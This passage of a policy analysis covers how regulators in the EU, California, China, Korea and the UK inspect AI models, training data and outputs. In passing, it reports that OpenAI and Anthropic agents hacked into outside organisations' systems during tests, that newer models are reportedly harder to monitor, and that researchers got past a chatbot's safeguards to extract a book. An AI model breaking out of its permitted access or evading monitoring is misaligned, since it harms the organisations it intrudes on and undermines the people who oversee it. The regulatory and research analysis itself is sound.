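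Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission hasn't published any of the replies. In October Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing them and that the Commission had also questioned Chinese companies.

The Office then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that they later handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

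In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Whether the Commission has evaluated a model

There is no public sign that the Commission has begun an evaluation under Article 92. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. This doesn't rule out an evaluation of another provider's model. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting doesn't mention such a consultation,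 though a public account might omit a confidential one.

Before August, the Commission could only access models if companies agreed. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in spring 2026, while Anthropic was slower to do so with Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that after August "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". The Commission hasn't announced using Article 92 to get access to Mythos.

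Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. The regulation doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission opens proceedings, so the first big case could rest largely on what the companies wrote about themselves. The organisations that the agents broke into may have their own records, which would be a better check on the companies' accounts.

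The Commission's enforcement of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives some idea of the likely pace. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### The Office's capacity

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The rest of the office's staff do many different jobs, so the total is a poor guide to how many people could examine a model.

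The policy group Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, although staff in other units may already do some of the work. Christoph also warned in May that a planned amendment to the AI Act would give the Office more systems to supervise.

Outside help can fill some of the gap. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender in six lots for technical assistance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Tips are especially useful to a small office that can't watch every model, and an employee may know about a problem the company left out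 of its answers.

Some critics think the Office is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

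### Objections from providers

The biggest legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers incidents that occur during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, Constantin reports. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen also told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

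The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that the company never released. It is harder to rely on if the same weak security also protects models already on the market, because Article 55 clearly applies to those. The courts may eventually have to decide, and until then a provider can't be sure which of its internal tests the Office can inspect.

Some technology companies also say that the rules are already outdated. Virkkunen replies that lawmakers expected the technology to change, so they required risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. These general duties should last longer than a fixed list of tests, but they leave providers less certain about how much they must do to comply.

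Secrecy is a reasonable concern because weights and source code are worth stealing, each additional person with access could leak them, and no fine or contract can undo a theft of weights. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, and by requiring the Commission to check their security before appointing them. The Commission can also give experts access to the provider's hosting infrastructure, which may let them test a model without taking a copy away.

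An evaluation also costs the provider money, because its engineers must set up the access, its lawyers must check the answers, and the regulation doesn't provide for payment for computing time. The provider's main protection is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Providers can also reduce the burden by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Christoph writes that companies outside the code, which in May included Meta, can expect more requests and will have to give more detailed answers. The groups that wrote to EU leaders in November argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

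### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If the science ministry suspects that a company has broken the Act's rules on labelling, safety or high-impact uses of AI, it can demand documents and send officials to the company's premises to inspect its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's Act include no power to enter premises, but the EU has a detailed list of ways to access a model, which Korea's Act lacks.

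The penalties are also much smaller. Korea's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A large AI company could easily afford this, so the ministry's orders and the bad publicity probably matter more.

The United Kingdom splits the work between the AI Security Institute, a technical government body, and regulators with legal powers over particular harms. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, by agreement with their developers. It has no legal powers, so it can't force a company to hand over a model or stop a release.

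Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. It can demand information, watch tests of a company's systems remotely, and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. As passed in 2023, the Act covers a chatbot only if it forms part of a regulated service, such as one that lets users share content with each other or search the web. The UK's data protection regulator can inspect documents and equipment and observe how a company handles personal data. Its fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher.

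A British regulator could therefore compel a company to explain why its chatbot exposed someone's personal data, but neither of these regulators has a general power to order a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The Institute can run that test if the developer agrees.

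## Training data: documents, samples and tests of the model

The European Union, California and China all require providers to account for the data used to train their models. In the EU and California, providers publish a summary of the data. In China, assessors also take samples of it. When a provider won't show its data, or an inspector suspects that some of it is missing, researchers can test the finished model for traces of particular texts.

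### What providers must publish

The AI Act requires providers to summarize their training data using a template that the AI Office released in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that the summary is meant to increase transparency and help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Providers must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model to the public by the time the model reaches the EU market, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*.

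The template is a six-page form. Providers identify themselves, the model and the kinds of data they used, then describe each source: public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data generated by other AI models. They also explain how they respected website owners' opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal material.

Some of the answers can be very coarse. For text, a provider picks one of three size bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so two datasets in that band can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a database, writes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that the limit on what any one summary can reveal is "set low by design".

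The questions about web pages are more useful. Providers must name their crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, and list the domains that supplied the most content. A newspaper that knows a crawler's name can search its own server logs for visits instead of relying on the provider's account.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and developers must post a summary before releasing a new system or a substantial update. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics from a court order. Developers must state:

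- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, what types of data they contain and roughly how many data points
- whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

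California's AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it by suing under its Unfair Competition Law, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI. As of January 2026, the attorney general hadn't said how detailed the law's "high-level summary" of training data must be.

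OpenAI and Anthropic both posted California summaries without contesting the requirement. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary dates the start of collection to around 2018. Sokhansanj describes both companies' summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. An illustrator can't use such broad categories to find out whether a model trained on a certain drawing. An inspector can't catch many lies in them either, because "public material" could describe a licensed encyclopaedia or a pirate library.

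### How good the summaries are

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scoring system for the EU summaries. It divides the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each check earns 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a weight for importance. The averages give one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand the information).

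In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They did find four from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template, though Microsoft didn't claim the document fulfilled it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
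| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Microsoft scored low partly for missing sections and partly for evasive answers. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik lost points because its list of public datasets referred readers to outside papers.

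These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. One researcher graded each summary and a second checked the grades, but neither had the training data, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was true. A provider that answers "no" to a question about scraping can skip the follow-up questions without losing points. Apertus, Bria and SmolLM each scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, but a provider that scraped in secret and answered "no" could have earned the same score.

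Many more summaries appeared once the AI Office could impose fines. On 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, most of them graded C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Later that month the Office sent requests to companies that hadn't published. The lab's newest count, on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, is 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The lab believes another 46 models lack a required summary, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The figure of 46 is preliminary because one summary can legally cover several versions of a model.

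The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The six that got an A or A+ for transparency all came from small European developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. Every graded summary from OpenAI or Anthropic got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Large companies have more data to describe and more lawsuits to worry about, which may explain the difference.

The August review found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Each version contains different pages, and a publisher that knew the version could look up whether its articles were included. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, even though the template explicitly asks for this. Mistral didn't name its crawler. Google sometimes used one document for a family of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed differences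 between related models.

Some statements are worded too vaguely to be false. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which is true whether or not it filtered anything. An inspector could make such a statement checkable by asking which filter the company ran, on which dataset, and how many items it removed.

According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the underlying content but can act on complaints. Complaints depend on somebody noticing an error, and errors are hard to spot in vague summaries.

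### The challenge to California's law

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company makes three constitutional arguments against it.

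The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. American courts can treat a trade secret as property, and publication destroys it. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Sokhansanj thinks it helps xAI that AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, and so covers models that companies built before they knew they would have to disclose anything.

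In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't described its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. California also argues that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries are general, which supports the state's argument. If such summaries satisfy the law, xAI can comply without telling its rivals much, but inspectors would have almost nothing to check.

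The free-speech argument is that California can't force a company to talk about how it builds its product. The answer may depend on which of three tests the court applies:

1. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it.
2. Under intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal used, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
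3. Under the more lenient *Zauderer* test, the state can generally require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because customers could use them to compare products. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. The judge said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under intermediate scrutiny but hadn't shown that it was likely to. On appeal, the company argues that the only interest California offered was "consumer curiosity" and that this isn't enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The state replies that information to help people choose between products is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG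 defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

xAI also calls the law too vague, since developers can't know what else a "high-level summary" must include beyond the twelve topics. Bernal was unconvinced. The company said that it didn't know what "dataset" meant but used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

A nonprofit group and 28 scholars and organisations support the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which compares the summary to an ingredient label. The comparison is legally fair, but AB 2013 does not provide for random checks like those that exposed many wrong food labels in 1994. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supports the state, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical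 and biological misuse, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a company has removed it.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the main case until it rules, but developers still have to publish the information the law requires.

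A broad ruling for xAI would also threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and other laws that require AI companies to disclose safety information, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to them.

### Sampling the data under the Chinese standard

China's GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that companies use to prepare for filing, requires more than a written summary. The standard, co-issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out checks on the data's sources and content and on the company's permission to use it.

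A company must sample each source, such as a web domain, data vendor or open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful, the company can't use the source. The company samples again after collection, applying the same limit, and then filters all the data before training. Assessors later review at least 10% of the company's sampling records.

Assessors check the filtered content by drawing at least 4,000 random items for each medium, such as text or images, and examining them by hand. At least 96% must be free of the 29 risks that apply to training data. Assessors also run keyword searches or classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) over at least 10% of the data, and 98% of the data checked this way must pass. This pass mark may be higher because software misses some violations.

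A sample of 4,000 can easily distinguish a bad dataset from a reasonably clean one. The 96% pass mark allows 160 bad items. If 5% of the dataset is bad, assessors should find about 200, and the dataset has roughly a one in 500 chance of passing. If 3% is bad, they should find about 120, and it will almost always pass.

The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare material. Suppose one document in 100,000 is unlawful. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

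1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.039, or about 4%.

If one document in 100,000 is unlawful, a dataset of a billion documents contains 10,000 unlawful ones. Assessors would have to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding one. The software check would cover 100 million documents, including about 1,000 of the unlawful ones, and might flag many of them. But the dataset would still pass, because the 98% pass mark allows up to 2 million bad documents in a check of that size.

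A pass mark makes much less sense for images of child sexual abuse, where a single item is a crime, than for rudeness or poor taste, which a company can only reduce. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of nearly 6 billion images and captions, by matching the images against records of known abuse images and checking similar ones. He found 3,226 suspected cases, many of which outside organisations confirmed. That is about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly have contained none. When inspectors know what they are looking for, a targeted search of the whole dataset is much better than a random sample.

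The standard also sets samples for the paperwork, and their strength varies a lot:

- For data that the company collected itself, assessors take at least 1,000 items and look for records of when and where it got them. They examine 100 of these more closely for material whose owner had forbidden collection, for instance through a website's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid. If 1% of the company's pages were off limits, the 100 would include none of them 37% of the time.
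- For open datasets, they check the licences of at least 10%. A company with 20 datasets might have two checked, so one unlicensed dataset would escape nine times out of ten.
- For purchased data, they examine the contracts and supporting documents for at least 10% of transactions.
- For data from users, they check at least 10% or 1,000 items for records that the user gave permission.

For copyright, assessors read the company's policies, interview the person in charge, ask the service test questions and look for a complaints channel. These checks can show whether the company has a system for handling copyright, but not whether it had permission to use all of its training data, because assessors don't compare the data with a list of protected works.

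### Data that the provider leaves out

All of these figures assume that assessors can sample the whole dataset. If a provider trains on a pirate library and then deletes it from the archive it shows them, every item they draw could be clean. A larger sample doesn't help, because assessors can't draw files that have been removed, and even reading the entire archive would establish only that the archive is clean.

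Inspectors therefore need records from outside the archive. Training logs may show how much text the model processed. A large gap between that figure and the size of the archive needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as passing the same data through the model several times. Storage bills, download histories and purchase contracts can reveal datasets that the provider didn't mention. Website owners' server logs are better evidence because the provider can't edit them.

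Lawsuits have exposed gaps of this kind. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt doesn't prove that Meta used more, but is a good reason to demand the download records. In a separate case in 2025, a judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Internal documents and testimony revealed this long before the company published a summary under either law.

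### Looking for traces in the model

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on. In the simplest version of the test, a tester measures how much probability the model gives to each actual next token in a document. If these probabilities are unusually high, the tester concludes that the developer probably trained the model on the document. The test usually requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't offer.

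The difficulty is that some texts are predictable anyway. Any competent model can complete a standard legal disclaimer, whether or not it has met that particular copy. A stronger method, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) call LiRA in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for this by comparison. The tester trains many similar models, some with the document and some without it, and measures how predictable each finds it. That produces two ranges of scores. The tester then calculates

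likelihood ratio = probability of the target model's score if it trained on the document ÷ probability of that score if it didn't.

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the document was in the training data. The catch is the cost of training so many models.

Early results on language models were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods that need less computation on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. Most did barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest two reasons. Developers train large models on vast amounts of text, often using each document only about once, so a single document leaves a faint trace. Texts also overlap. A news article may be absent from the dataset while its main paragraphs appear in dozens of other pages, which makes it unclear whether the article should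 count as part of the training data.

Other researchers had reported better results, but many had accidentally made the problem easier by taking their training texts from before a certain date and their comparison texts from after it. A program could separate the two groups by the dates and words in them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods that did not use the model did better than the published attacks on eight such test sets. Good results on these test sets are therefore not evidence about what is in the model.

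The most serious objection concerns false accusations. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data, with a method that catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The inspector will make 50 correct accusations and 495 false ones. To use the method responsibly, the inspector must know its false-positive rate, which is 5% in this example. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the text in question, which no outsider can build. Testing other texts doesn't solve this, because they may be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

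A publisher that prepares in advance can test whether a developer collected its pages. It could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to hide on its website, and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures how predictable the model finds each string. If the developer never collected the page, the hidden string has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable. An inspector could use the same method to test whether a company respects opt-outs, by placing a string on a page that crawlers are told to avoid.

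However, a single hidden string may leave too little trace to detect. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They couldn't reliably detect sentences that appeared 100 times. They could detect longer ones repeated 1,000 times, though far from perfectly. A developer that removes duplicates before training could delete many of these repetitions.

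Testers can also combine weak signals from many documents. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) did this to distinguish data that Pythia's developers had trained on from similar data they had held back, with no false positives in its experiments. An author could try this with a large body of published work and comparable unpublished drafts, but few people have both. If the drafts differ in style from the published work, the test can again give false positives.

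Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA, the more compute-intensive method, on a larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They applied it to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used more than 20 billion tokens of web text to train the comparison models. LiRA worked better than chance, so the failure of the less compute-intensive tests didn't mean that the models kept no trace of their training texts. But in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that the method ranks a training text above an unused one seven times out of ten.

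When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, many verdicts on individual documents changed so often that they were no better than a coin toss. Such evidence is too weak to support a fine over one article. The models were also tiny compared with today's leading ones. To repeat the exercise on a commercial model, an inspector would need its training recipe and a lot of computing power.

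### Extracting whole books

A false accusation that a model was trained on a text is much less likely if the model can reproduce a long passage of it word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the models would continue with exactly the next 50. They took the books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used.

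To have an even chance of producing 50 tokens exactly, a model must give the right token a probability of about 98.6% at each step. If it gave each right token a 50% chance, which would already be high for a novel, it would succeed less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Coincidence is therefore not a plausible explanation when a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was 0.13%. In later work on the same model, researchers generated almost the whole *Harry Potter* book from only its opening words. Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books.

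Extracting a text from a model is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but failing to extract it is very weak evidence that it wasn't, since a model can learn from a book without memorising it. The method therefore works best for famous books, which people have copied widely online, and worst for books by obscure authors, who may have no other way to find out whether their work was used. It also doesn't reveal where the developer got the text. A few quoted lines could come from reviews, although an entire novel probably means that the developer had at least one full copy.

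These experiments relied on open weights, but extraction can also work through an ordinary commercial service. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 by asking for continuations. They recovered nearly 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the book, or its safeguards may have been better at hiding what it had memorised, and an inspector with the weights could find out which.

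### Proof of training data

All these tests start with a text that someone suspects was in the training data. A regulator may instead want to check the provider's complete list of training data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed "proof of training data", a way for a provider to prove which data produced a set of weights.

During training, the provider saves regular copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. It also keeps the data in the exact order it was used, along with the code, the settings and the random starting point. It gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of these records, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. The inspector then picks some stretches between checkpoints and repeats the training. If the records are accurate, each repeated stretch should produce weights close to those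 in the next checkpoint. The inspector has to allow some tolerance because computer chips introduce small differences.

Repeating a sample of the training run takes much less computing power than repeating all of it. If the run is divided into 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 20 chosen at random, the check uses about 2% of the original computing power. If the provider falsified 100 stretches, the inspector has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 2%, so a small amount of hidden data could easily go undetected.

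Another check takes less computation because the inspector can run it on every checkpoint without repeating any training. It relies on the fact that models temporarily do better on data they have just processed. If a provider secretly trained on pirated novels and replaced them in its records with encyclopaedia articles, the next checkpoint shouldn't show the expected improvement on those articles. The check is better at exposing data that the provider falsely claims to have used than at detecting small amounts of undisclosed data.

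The inspector also needs to check the model's starting weights. A provider could train a model on forbidden data, falsely present the result as random starting weights, and then keep perfect records of all later training. Choi and colleagues address this by having the provider commit in advance to the random numbers that generate the weights, so the inspector can regenerate them.

The protocol requires far more from a provider than a published summary does. The provider must keep the records from the first day, because it can't reconstruct lost checkpoints later. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires providers to keep such records. The provider must also let the inspector use the full data and weights, probably on the provider's premises, and someone has to pay for the computing. The researchers tested their methods on language models far smaller than today's leading ones, so a regulator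 would need a trial at full scale before relying on the results.

In principle, cryptography could remove the need to show anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such proofs for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Leading language models have many thousands of times more weights and take a huge number of training steps, so this isn't yet practical for them. A proof would also show only that the provider used the data it committed to, and somebody would still have to check whether that data was lawful.

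## Testing a model's answers from outside

Inspectors can test a model with only outside access by asking it questions and grading the answers, even if the provider won't show what went into it. China's national standard specifies such a test down to the number of questions and the pass mark, so we can calculate what a pass proves.

### The Chinese output test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard is mainly a guide for providers, though regulators and outside evaluators can use it too. The provider first writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of content it produces. The provider must update the bank at least once a month. It also writes the rules for deciding whether an answer contains a risk.

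The test has three parts:

1. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. The qualified rate, meaning the share of answers free of all 31 risks, must be at least 90%.
2. Software, such as keyword lists or classifiers, grades the answers to at least 1,000 random questions, with the same pass mark.
3. People ask at least 300 questions from each of two other banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

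The second refusal bank catches a chatbot that refuses everything, which would do very well on the rest of the test. The samples of 300 are large enough to distinguish a model that wrongly answers 8% of the questions it should refuse, which has about a 3% chance of passing, from one that wrongly answers 3%, which has about a 98% chance.

A bigger weakness is that companies can train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't instruct companies to keep those questions out of the assessment. Inspectors can check for this by writing new questions on the same risks and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

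The test also grades the model's output before any filters act on it, so the answers users receive may be safer than the score suggests.

Companies once had to prepare far more questions. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

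### What a 90% pass shows

With a sample of 1,000, a company can pass with up to 100 bad answers. If every answer is an independent draw, the chance of passing one of the two 90% checks depends on how often the model really fails:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test distinguishes well between an 8% failure rate and a 12% one, but near the pass mark the result is mostly luck. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails 10% of the time, a regulator would have to allow only about 84 bad answers instead of 100.

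In practice, a model's answers aren't fully independent. A bank may contain many versions of one question, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. If the questions came in groups of ten, and a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, 1,000 questions would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. A model with a 12% failure rate would then pass the test about a third of the time.

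The company can also influence the score through its choice of questions. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. If a model fails 15% of the required questions and 2% of 870 easy ones, its failure rate over the whole bank is 9.3%, and it would probably pass.

With a single pass mark, a model can pass while failing the questions on an entire risk, and small samples make weaknesses harder to find. If the bank has only the minimum of 20 questions on invasion of privacy, about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that answers all ten acceptably could still fail about a quarter of all such questions. Inspectors could avoid both problems by setting a separate pass mark for each risk and drawing a few hundred questions on it, but 300 questions on each of 31 risks would mean grading 9,300 answers.

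### Failures that happen rarely

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 questions that is 0.3%, so a service that answered 10 million similar questions could give 30,000 bad answers.

Random samples miss rare failures just as they miss rare items in training data. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 answers, a random test of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure.

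The same question can get different answers because most services choose words partly at random. If a model answers a question badly one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while asking ten times reduces that chance to 11%. The Chinese output test doesn't require testers to repeat questions.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeats prompts in this way and multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures will occur. It found that this estimate can differ by a factor of ten or more between models with similar scores on an ordinary safety test. The ratios between models also depended on the definition of failure, and changed, for example, when the researchers counted gibberish as a failure.

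Proving that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a million evaluations on variations of school maths problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the results showed only that its failure rate was below 0.00053%, or about five in a million. On one type of problem, two models both got more than 99.9% right, yet one failed more than twice as often as the other. Software can check maths answers reliably, but a similar claim about safety would require somebody to grade a million answers about self-harm or explosives.

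Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests. One is importance sampling, in which testers choose questions that are likely to cause failures and then correct the estimate for that choice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common, studies them and works back to the original rate. It produced good estimates for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. When the researchers used the same number of human or automated labels on ordinary random sampling, they found no failures in most cases.

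However, the ALE estimates could be far too low when the search missed some kinds of failure, or far too high when one rare failure dominated the result. In the harder coding tests, the method also used earlier and later versions of the model, which inspectors with only outside access wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can leave a real danger undiscovered, while one that is too high wastes inspectors' time.

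### Choosing questions that tell the inspector more

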